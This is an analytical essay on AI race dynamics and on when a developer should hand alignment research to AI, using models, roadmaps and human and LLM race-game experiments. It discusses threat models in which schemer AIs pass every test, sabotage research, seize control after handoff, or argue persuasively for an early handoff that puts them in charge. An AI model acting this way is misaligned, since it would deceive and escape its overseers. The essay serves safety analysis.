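On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) described its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

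The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs would increase research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the labs would speed up, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

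Developers deciding when to hand off would respond similarly. If audits raised σ from 0.2 to 0.25, the three developers in the handoff example would wait 5.6 months instead of 6.0. Their risk would fall from 12.1 to 9.9 percent, but it would have fallen to 9.0 percent if they had still waited 6.0 months. Handing off earlier would cancel about 30 percent of the improvement.

Gan adds that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too, because each lab would gain by breaking it. That may not hold, because the labs in the model set their research shares only once, so none can threaten to speed up if another breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such responses can sustain a slowdown. The accord might help if its auditors told rivals how much of a company's research was still checked by people, but it does not require companies to make audit results public.

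### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes a pause but outlines a law with speed limits, which is closer to a common rule. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

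Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, add a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

Gan's equations give a similar answer. Gan includes a rule that labs may do research only with models that have reached a certain age, and a 21-month lag uses up a year's lead. In the same equations, a two-month lag lengthens the 18-month takeoff by about two and a half months, and a three-month lag lengthens it by about three and a half. If the safety share stays at 5 percent, the two-month lag leaves the probability of catastrophe almost unchanged. Most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous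 to use, so the risk from the extra exposure cancels the benefit of what the labs learn.

That result leaves out the best reason for waiting, because the step hazard in Gan's model does not depend on which AI helped build the next one. The AI Futures Project, which suggests a nine-month lag, points out that the lag would delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. A developer that uses the wait to test the new model reduces this danger. With the usual inputs, the residual misalignment risk falls from 40 percent to only 36 or 37 percent after two weeks, but to 27 percent after two months and 22 percent after three.

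If the wait set a minimum handoff date, it would change nothing for a developer that already planned to check its AI for six months. It would restrain the developers under the most pressure, such as one with four equal rivals, which would otherwise hand off after three weeks. But Anthropic's version of the wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so a company could follow it exactly and still hand alignment research to a new model on the first day. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's version and calls it far too short.

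Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. A rule that binds only American companies cannot safely last longer than that lead. The difference between 69 months under Gan's common rule and 30 months with a one-year deadline illustrates the same problem.

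### How far apart the developers are

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months in raw capability. It also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The second estimate is longer because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. Only the second estimate fits the definition of a lead, L, used here. Neither estimate covers the gaps between the leading American companies, which matter most for a race like Gan's.

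A benchmark gap shows roughly how long ago the leader's released model was as good as the rival's is now. The rival may need longer than that to catch up if it has been copying the leader, or less time if AI has made research faster since. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate. A rival with the same speedup could make the progress in four months that used to take eight. Benchmarks of released models also miss anything either company hasn't released.

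Mistaking such a gap for L can change the date a great deal. In the original one-rival example, a rival that arrives after 12 months on average leaves time to wait 3.3 months. The wait falls to 2.0 months if the average is eight months, and to four days if it is four months.

A benchmark gap is an even weaker guide to H, which also depends on how long the rival will check its AI before handing off. A rival that is eight months behind the developer but willing to skip all checks could hand off before one that is level with the developer but plans to check for a year. To estimate H, a developer needs to know what its rivals would accept as safe enough, which capability scores don't measure.

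## Dividing a lead between checking the AI and the time it needs afterwards

In the handoff version of the racing-to-the-precipice model, a developer that knows roughly how long its lead is can spend all of it checking the AI and hand off just before its rival is able to, because the first handoff ends the race. In reality, the AI would still have work to do after the handoff, and by then the rival would have caught up.

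Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, explains that while the AI aligns its successors, it must stay strong enough to deal with outside dangers, so it cannot advance as slowly as it could if safety were the only concern. The essay measures the extra safety work in lead time. If that work would slow the AI down by three months in total, the AI needs three months of lead, minus any time it can gain along the way by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to act.

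The essay gives the AI a better than 90 percent chance of managing these risks with about one month of lead, provided that it starts out aligned, competent and wise enough to make each successor better in the same respects. The essay puts a question mark after this estimate and shows no calculation for it. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that although alignment is probably solvable with enough time, developers won't have that time on the current path.

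### Why a faster AI may not be worth waiting for

A more capable AI would work faster after the handoff, so a developer might want to train one before handing off. Redwood Research mostly rejects this argument. It would require an AI at least somewhat better than a superhuman AI researcher for any handoff, and it expects such an AI to already run perhaps 30 times as fast as a person. People will need at least a few months to make the handoff safe, so they are the bottleneck.

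Suppose the work after handoff would take human researchers two years. An AI 20 times as fast would finish in about five weeks, and one 500 times as fast in a day and a half. Five weeks matter little to a developer with a year's lead, but they are more than a third of a three-month lead. Training the faster AI also uses up part of the lead, and that AI is more likely to be a schemer. The slower AI can decide later whether to hand over to a stronger one, and it can do much more work on that question than people could in the same time.

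### How much of the lead to keep

Redwood Research suggests comparing what more checking would add with what the AI could do with the same time. To put numbers on this, let L be the lead and p the wait before handoff, both in months. With the usual inputs, the residual misalignment risk at handoff is m = 0.4e^(−0.2p). The AI then has L − p months left. Suppose that even an aligned AI fails with probability

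n = 0.25e^(−(L − p))

This is 25 percent if no time is left and 9 percent if a month is left, which fits the essay's estimate. The chance that the AI is aligned and also succeeds is

S(p) = (1 − 0.4e^(−0.2p)) · (1 − 0.25e^(−(L − p)))

Waiting longer raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 0.2m/(1 − m) per month and lowers the second at a rate of n/(1 − n). The best date is therefore the one at which

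0.2m/(1 − m) = n/(1 − n)

The left side falls during the wait and the right side rises, so there is only one such date.

| Lead | Wait before handoff | Time left for the AI | Risk at handoff | Chance of success | Chance if the whole lead goes to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 28% | 67% | 59% |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 1.8 months | 17% | 79% | 66% |
| 12 months | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 6.5% | 92% | 72% |

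A leader with a three-month lead has only a 59 percent chance of success whether it spends all of that time checking the AI or none of it. As the lead grows, the leader should spend about four fifths of each additional month on checking. If the lead is shorter than about 23 days, the leader should hand alignment research to the AI immediately.

Knowing the lead makes a large difference. When a rival took 12 months to arrive on average but could arrive at any time, the developer waited only 3.3 months. The other inputs also matter less when the lead is known. With a six-month lead, halving or doubling the initial risk moves the handoff to 3.5 or 4.9 months, compared with 1.8 or 8.7 when the rival's arrival was uncertain. Halving or doubling the safety learning rate, σ, moves the handoff by less than a week.

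The 25 percent chance of failure with no time left is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the best wait as long as the chance of failure with one month left stays at 9 percent. The best wait would be 4.2 months if an AI with no time left failed half the time, and 4.5 months if it failed 15 percent of the time.

A month may not be enough. Nardo (2026), in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, expects the AIs to spend much of their time consulting people, because they may need help with philosophy or forecasting and will have to find out what people want. Some experts might spend months answering their questions. If the AI took three months to reach the same 91 percent chance of success, a leader with a six-month lead should hand off after 3.8 months instead of 4.2, and one with a 12-month lead after 7.5 instead of 9.1. A leader with only three months should wait slightly longer,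 2.0 months instead of 1.8, because a slow AI could do little with the extra time from an earlier handoff.

### If the lead is only a guess

Overestimating the lead does more harm than underestimating it. If a leader plans for a six-month lead but has only five months, its chance of success is about 2 percentage points lower than with the best plan. If it has seven months, its chance is about 1 point lower. If it has only four, the rival catches up before the planned handoff.

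Suppose the lead is equally likely to be three months or nine, being overtaken is worth 0.3, and the leader cannot react to the rival's arrival. The leader's best plan is to hand off after 2.3 months, which is worth 0.70. Waiting past month three in the hope of a nine-month lead is worth at most 0.59, so it would be a mistake to plan for the average lead of six months and wait 4.2 months.

A leader that can see the rival catch up, and can hand off the same day, has a better option. It can keep checking the AI until month three and hand off then if the rival catches up. If the rival doesn't, the leader knows it has nine months and can wait until month 6.6. This plan is worth 0.73, but the leader must be ready to hand off by month three, even though it hopes to wait much longer.

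### The AI 2040 roadmap

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, and they propose delaying it until 2040. They would prefer to do this through a verified agreement between the United States and China. An accompanying alignment roadmap, by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes what a company should do without such an agreement. It assumes that the company's leaders take the danger seriously and that its rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months.

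This is close to Plan C in an earlier paper, Greenblatt's (2025) *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which orders the possible responses by how much political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a less willing company does what it can. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, rising to 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort.

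The roadmap has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI roughly triples the effective research labor of an AI company.
2. **Mitigation** follows, as the company keeps building stronger systems and uses them for safety work.
3. **The pause** begins when an AI has the minimum capability for a handoff. The company stops scaling (making its AI generally more capable) and spends most of its lead on making that AI safe to hand off to.
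4. **After the handoff**, the AIs decide the strategy and use the rest of the lead.

The reason to pause so late is that AI speeds up safety research more as it improves, so a month of pausing achieves more near the handoff than earlier. Gan found that pausing early was usually best, but assumed that safety research becomes at most three times as productive. The roadmap relies on a larger gain, from AIs that can do the safety research themselves.

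A company should pause before its AI reaches the minimum capability for handoff if it cannot keep control of the AI until then, or if its lead is long enough for two pauses. It could slow down early if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, because they would slow down too. It should scale beyond the minimum before handing off if a stronger AI would make the safety work go much faster and the company could still control it. If decades were available, Redwood Research would slow AI development throughout, or pause immediately.

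After the handoff, the AIs can try to keep a rival from building a misaligned superintelligence by sharing their alignment methods with it, staying ahead of it, getting governments to restrain it, or sabotaging it. Sharing works only if the methods add little development time, because a rival in a hurry will not adopt methods that slow it down much. Those methods also slow the leader, so the AIs need the most time in reserve when sharing would fail.

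Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the roadmap. The 79 percent chance of success for a six-month lead is therefore much higher than their view implies. If the initial risk were 80 percent and checking removed only 10 percent of it a month, the chance of success would drop to 47 percent. The leader would hand off after 4.9 months, still before its lead ran out.

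### The case for handing off early

According to one extension of Greenblatt's account, a leader should hand off alignment research early, at a relatively low level of AI capability and after relatively little checking. The argument is about a well-meaning company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose AI appears capable and aligned but might be a schemer that has passed every test.

The first premise is that the company has far more difficult thinking to do than it has time for. It may have three months before a rival's AI starts improving itself rapidly. Dealing with that safely could require advances in machine learning and philosophy that would normally take 25 to 125 years, 100 to 500 times as long as the company has.

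The second is that an AI with the judgment of a good human expert could do this work in time. It might think 50 times as fast as a person. Running 100,000 copies in place of 1,000 people might make the work another 10 to 20 times as fast, and working around the clock might triple the speed again. Together these would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast, well above the 500 times required.

Third, an AI with noticeably worse judgment would not be good enough. Work on strategy or philosophy is hard to break into small tasks, so such an AI would go off course no matter how many copies the company ran.

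The fourth premise is that people cannot check this work without losing most of the speed. They have to understand a new theory to judge it, and understanding it takes nearly as long as developing it. If people check everything that matters, the AI might speed up the work by a factor of 10, but not 100.

More capable AIs are more likely to be schemers and better at hiding it. If the company cannot check the AI's work after handoff, it should choose the least capable AI with good enough judgment. Stopping at that level of capability also leaves more of the lead for checking the AI before handoff and for the AI's work afterwards.

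A company that waits too long to hand off can end up training one stronger AI after another, with less time left to use each one. Suppose it has six months and spends four checking its AI, then discovers that the AI needs three months to deal with the rival. Only two remain. It spends one of them training a stronger AI that could do the job in six weeks, but now it has only a month left. It can train a still stronger AI, which leaves even less time, or hand off to one that cannot finish. Either way, nobody has checked the new AI, so the four months of checking were mostly wasted.

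The calculation above does not include this spiral, because it assumes the leader knows from the start how much time the AI will need. A leader can partly protect itself by estimating that time at the beginning of the pause, before it has used most of its lead.

### How strong the case is

Nobody has measured how much thinking the company would have to do. If the workload were only 10 times as long as the lead, people could keep checking the AI's work and the company would not need to hand off the research.

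The speedup is also doubtful because some of the work isn't thinking. Running experiments and negotiating with governments also take time. By Amdahl's law, if 1 percent of the work stays at its ordinary speed, no AI can finish the whole job more than 100 times as fast. The consultations that Nardo expects would count toward that 1 percent. If the workload is 100 to 500 times as long as the lead, a handoff might therefore miss the deadline too, in which case the company would need more time whether or not it handed off the work.

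The argument also leaves out events that could help the company while it waits. Governments might reach an agreement, or the rival might run into trouble. Waiting until the sixth month gives these events five more months to happen before a handoff can fail than handing off in the first. This is a good reason to wait longer, but it may change the best handoff date only slightly. Suppose each month before handoff brings a 5 percent chance of an agreement that makes success certain. With a six-month lead, the best wait grows from 4.2 months to only 4.4. The leader already has a 79 percent chance of success, and an agreement helps only in the other 21 percent of cases, so a month's chance of one adds only about 1 percentage point.

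The company's leaders, or its government, could also use the AI to seize power. An AI with good strategic judgment would be useful for a coup, and human checks offer little protection if the plotters control them. Dividing the lead between checking time and reserve does not address this danger.

The risk of model theft, by contrast, strengthens the case for an early handoff. A rival that steals a very capable AI can use it for its own research and sharply reduce the lead. A company with poor security should therefore be reluctant to train a more capable model than it needs, or to hold one for long before handing off.

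The premise about schemers could be wrong as well. Some misalignment seems to come from badly designed training tasks or mistaken grading. A more capable AI might learn from fewer examples, which would let people design and grade each one more carefully. A somewhat stronger AI could then be safer, and it might be worth using part of the lead to train one.

### Buying more time

A leader can also try to lengthen its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen treat this as a priority throughout the roadmap, especially in the second and third phases. For example, AI could help governments verify an agreement to slow down, or demonstrate dangers that officials now doubt. It could also develop weapons that strengthen the leading country's position, though these would be very dangerous if a misaligned AI took control of them.

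In the calculation, an extra month of lead raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points for a leader with three months and by about 1 point for a leader with 12. A leader with a shorter lead therefore gains more from each extra month but has less time to arrange it.

A slowdown by both sides could reduce risk more than any division of the lead. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a second country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the second country holds back, the first adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, and winning may not be worth that.

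The AIs might also slow the race after the handoff, giving the leader more time. Nardo thinks they could do this within a couple of weeks, because they too would worry about losing control of their successors. They might negotiate better than people, and rivals might trust them more because the rivals can inspect an AI's code. The argument about trust is weak for now, since inspecting a model's weights does not reliably reveal what it intends to do. If the AIs could slow the race quickly, the leader could reserve less of its lead for after the handoff and use more of it to check the AIs beforehand.

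A handoff may also be temporary. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026) lists reversibility as one way handoffs differ. Nardo suggests that AIs might return decisions to people once they had dealt with the immediate danger, or if they could not make their successors trustworthy. A developer that expects this might be more willing to hand off early. But it would most need control back if the AI were misaligned, and it cannot count on a misaligned AI to return it.

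### Letting a rival overtake

Carlsmith calls using a lead for safety work "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", in which a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. A developer might drop out because it considers the risk unacceptable whatever others do, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on its rivals. The developers that stay in the race can still cause the catastrophe.

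The roadmap includes a version of this called "self immolation", in which the company stops scaling, puts all its resources into safety, and gives the results to whoever overtakes it. Giving up its lead would also show governments that its warnings were sincere. One objection is that the new leader might not use the company's safety methods, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this objection is convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. They think a company is quite unlikely to choose to be overtaken, but that people may later see this as the obviously right choice.

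Whether the leader should let its rival overtake depends mostly on the rival. A leader three months ahead has at best a 67 percent chance of success. If it doesn't mind who wins, it should drop out only if the leader's help would raise the rival's chance above 67 percent. That is possible if the rival is already careful or would have much longer to check its AI. If enmity is 0.5, the rival's success is worth at most 0.5 to the leader, so the leader should not drop out even if the rival is perfectly safe.

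Greenblatt and Larsen also consider emulating human brains on computers, so that faster human minds could do the research instead of handing it to AI. They estimate that this is three to five years away even with powerful AI and a huge effort, which is too long for a company with a lead of only months.

### Scaling too fast and handing off too late

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to act much less sensibly than the roadmap recommends, scaling past the minimum capability too quickly and then handing off too late because they want to keep people involved. Redwood Research suggests this is because handing off sounds more frightening than building a stronger AI. A company may never decide to hand off, and instead find that its AI works too fast for anyone to follow.

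*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing off *trust* from handing off *decisions*. A developer hands off trust when its AI could take over if it tried. It hands off decisions when the AI chooses the strategy in practice, even if people still approve it. Kokotajlo's team expects the people in charge of powerful AI to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

In the calculation, the developer gives the AI enough power to take over and hands it the decisions on the same day. If the power comes first, the time in between may help neither with checking the AI nor with the AI's own work. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead gives its AI enough power to take over after two months but keeps making the decisions until month five. If checking after month two comes too late to prevent a takeover, the next three months don't lower the 27 percent risk, and the AI has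 only one month left to work. The chance of success is then 66 percent, compared with 79 percent if the leader hands over both power and decisions after 4.2 months.

A gap can still make sense, because an AI might be honest and obedient but have poor judgment or somewhat different goals, much as a board might trust a chief executive not to steal the company but disagree about its direction. In that case, people should keep making the decisions for longer. Kokotajlo is therefore somewhat unsure of the team's forecast.

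Kokotajlo argues that, as a first approximation, developers should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt replied that giving up control could be right even when there is a serious chance that the AI is scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. Kokotajlo agrees that this can happen. The calculation supports Greenblatt when the lead is short, since a leader with three months hands off at a 28 percent risk, compared with 6.5 percent for a leader with 12 months.

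A company could also waste the time it reserved for its AI after handing off the research. Redwood Research warns that the company might ignore the AI's advice to slow down, or order it to advance as fast as possible. In the essay's example, the leaders prefer a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent risk of takeover, to a 20 percent chance of building it safely. Reserving a month or two would achieve little with such leaders unless they also agreed in advance to let the AI use that time.

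## Whether people and AI systems race as the models predict

Race models assume that developers compare payoffs and choose the best response to their rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will act this rationally. No company has yet fully handed alignment research to AI, so nobody can test the assumption directly. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who raced for money, scientists who compete for credit, and AI systems that researchers put in similar situations.

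### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played rival technology companies. In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. A safe player earns 1 point if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who is ahead when the race ends wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

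The winner may have a setback that wipes out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser runs no such risk and keeps its small earnings either way. Losing is therefore only slightly better than having a setback, much as it is for a developer with an enmity near 1.

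In a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules give each player these expected payoffs in points:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both play safe. But a single unsafe move is enough to win the race by half a step, and the same temptation leads two evenly matched teams in the racing-to-the-precipice model to take no precautions. Unlike those teams, the volunteers could see each other's moves and respond in the next round.

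Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They preregistered the prediction that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time at both levels. In a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, players chose it 64 percent of the time. So people did respond to risk, but only weakly. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

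The researchers also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. At its standard setting, it predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. Its predictions come close to the real figures only if copying is so unreliable that a player switches to a strategy earning 50 points more just 62 percent of the time.

The evidence that players responded to their rivals is better, though it comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. When the players were level and a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. If the analysis allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds rise by only about a third, which could be due to chance. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

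The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely significant, and it disappears if the analysis leaves out how players began the race. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with a lead raising the odds of an unsafe move. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that a developer will cut its safety checks because it has fallen behind.

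A handoff differs from this game in ways that could make people either more careful or less. The volunteers risked a few pounds, a setback hurt nobody else, and they could return to safe moves after an unsafe one. They also could not wait for their technology to become safer. The experiment can show whether people react to danger and to a rival's last move, but not how long they would wait before a choice they could make only once.

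### Scientists competing for a larger prize

Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, whose careers offer bigger rewards than £2. Solving some proteins brings far more attention than solving others, so they could test whether competitors hurry more when the prize is larger. They started with about 129,000 structures deposited by 2018 and kept 20,434, mainly by limiting the data to papers about a single structure and to the first structure of each protein. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its paper would get, measured the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, and combined three technical scores into a quality index.

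Hill and Stein measure the effect of competition by comparing ordinary labs with publicly funded groups that care less about being first. The publicly funded groups publish about a fifth of their structures in journals, while other labs publish more than four fifths. These groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, whereas other labs spent less time on them. Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes ordinary labs finish a high-potential structure more than four months sooner than a low-potential one, a cut of about 20 percent, and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

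That is a little over half of the raw difference in quality. The rest could arise because important proteins are harder to solve, or because the public groups feel some competition too. Hasty scientists choosing popular proteins cannot explain the whole pattern, because the quality difference also appears among projects led by the same scientist.

These scientific races are far from winner-take-all. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Northwestern University's business school magazine, the second team's paper gets 21 percent fewer citations and is nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. Measured by citations, the second-place value, w, is about 0.79. Scientists rush even though they would keep most of the credit if they finished second, so AI developers who expect to lose nearly everything by finishing second may rush more.

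The effect is also about as large as the one-rival handoff calculation predicts. If we set w to 0.79 and raise the rival hazard, H, by 60 percent, to match how much more often high-potential proteins end up in races, the best wait falls by 16 percent, from 11.3 months to 9.5. In the raw data, scientists spent 11 percent less time on high-potential proteins, and competition accounts for a 20 percent cut when public groups are used as the comparison. The calculation's other inputs are invented, so the agreement is partly luck, but nothing in it suggests that scientists ignore competition or panic over it.

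Hill and Stein's evidence is less informative about catastrophe. Other teams can redo a poor structure, so the scientists' behavior cannot show how much more careful a developer would be before a handoff it could not undo.

### The same race with AI players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Han and Fernández Domingos, had seven language models play the two-company version of the volunteers' game, each against a copy of itself. Five were lighter, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

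Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves 17 percent of the time, Sonnet 5 22 percent, Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4 nano 54 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People were at 56 percent. The models also differed in how they reacted to risk, as these shares of unsafe moves over whole races show:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the copying model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
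| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while OpenAI's two models barely changed. Opus 5 changed the most, from nearly always unsafe at 10 percent risk to nearly always safe at 90. Its average unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it was also safe at 60 percent. Under the payoffs above, two companies that both play this way do better at every risk level than two that both do the opposite. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself that behaved the same way, so the result does not show what it would do against a rival that played unsafely while it played safely.

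A model can match people's average without playing like them. GPT-5.4 nano came within two points of the human average, but its rival's last move barely predicted its next one, whereas for people that was the best predictor. Of the seven models, only Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect. People's play also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found people in all of them, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three.

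Only the two OpenAI models played against more than one rival. In theory, more competitors should make safe play harder to sustain. GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4 nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model shows a clear trend, and each figure comes from only 30 races. Adding a company also changed the payoffs in every round, so even a clear trend could have come from the payoffs rather than the number of companies.

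Pham and colleagues warn that a model may choose a sensible-looking move without following the game. They gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, the model's share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. Stronger models would probably do much better on the arithmetic, but their choices might still change from one story to another.

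### Dilemmas with higher stakes

The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* are closer to handoff in one respect, because each side chooses only once. An AI model wrote the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios from a catalog of AI risks. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

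This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, like the first version of the NovaMind and Chronos AI example, where each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. The benchmark treats races to build more capable AI this way, though its 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas also cover other subjects. When 15 models each played against a copy of themselves in these games, both copies cooperated 47 percent of the time on average. The prediction that every player will race is nearly right for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose copies both cooperated in 2 percent of cases, but almost entirely wrong for Claude Opus 4.5, whose copies did so in 98 percent.

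Changing the payoffs changed the models' behavior, though not always as theory predicts. A *Stag Hunt* is like the second version of the NovaMind example, where trust is enough for both firms to delay. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of the Stag Hunts, compared with 18 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 59 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemmas to 31 percent in the Stag Hunts. In games of *Chicken*, where the worst outcome for each side is that neither backs down, 77 percent of the time the models either both held back or settled on an equally good outcome. This suggests that a worse outcome from racing together can deter AI systems from racing, at least when backing down would avoid it.

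The AI models had nothing at stake in any of these scenarios and could not wait a month to learn more. The benchmark tests how they respond to the order of the payoffs, but not whether they would accept the right amount of risk, which a handoff date depends on.

### Asking an AI when to hand off

Developers already let AI systems design experiments, and asking one when to hand off the rest of alignment research would be a small step. If the advice resembles how the models played in these studies, it could depend heavily on which model the developer asks. A company might get a case for speed from a Gemini model and a case for caution from GPT-5 nano, even if it described the same race to both.

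The wording of the question could matter as much. Pham and colleagues asked models to play an executive and varied how they described that executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a chief executive tells an AI adviser that the company is bold, the advice may reflect little more than that description.

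Even a neutral table of payoffs can change an AI model's answer. *GT-HarmBench* found that when numerical payoffs were added to its stories, the share of outcomes that were best for both sides together fell by about 11 percentage points on average. Given only the numbers, AI models chose to race in 91 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. A developer that gives its AI adviser a bare race model may therefore push it toward the selfish answer. That answer could be correct for the game as written, but the game may not match the developer's situation. The developer should put the question to more than one AI model, with and without the numbers, and find out why any answers differ.

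Rivals may have AI advisers too. In *GT-HarmBench*, pairing different models lowered the rate of good outcomes by 6 percentage points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side helped the most, raising the rate by 31 points across all the games. This result is some reason to have an outside evaluator propose dates to several developers at once.

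Promises sometimes backfired in Chicken, because AI models often pressed ahead when the other side promised to back down. The rate at which neither side backed down rose from 6 percent to 26 percent when the sides exchanged messages, and to 38 percent when they signed contracts. If a developer announces a long wait in the hope that its rivals will relax, the rivals' AI advisers might recommend using the time to overtake it.

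None of these studies asked a model about a decision that would increase its own power. An AI that recommends a handoff date may be recommending when to put itself in charge, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to argue persuasively for an early date. Developers can use an AI adviser to find errors in their calculation, but they have to estimate the residual misalignment risk from tests that the AI being considered for the handoff did not design or grade.
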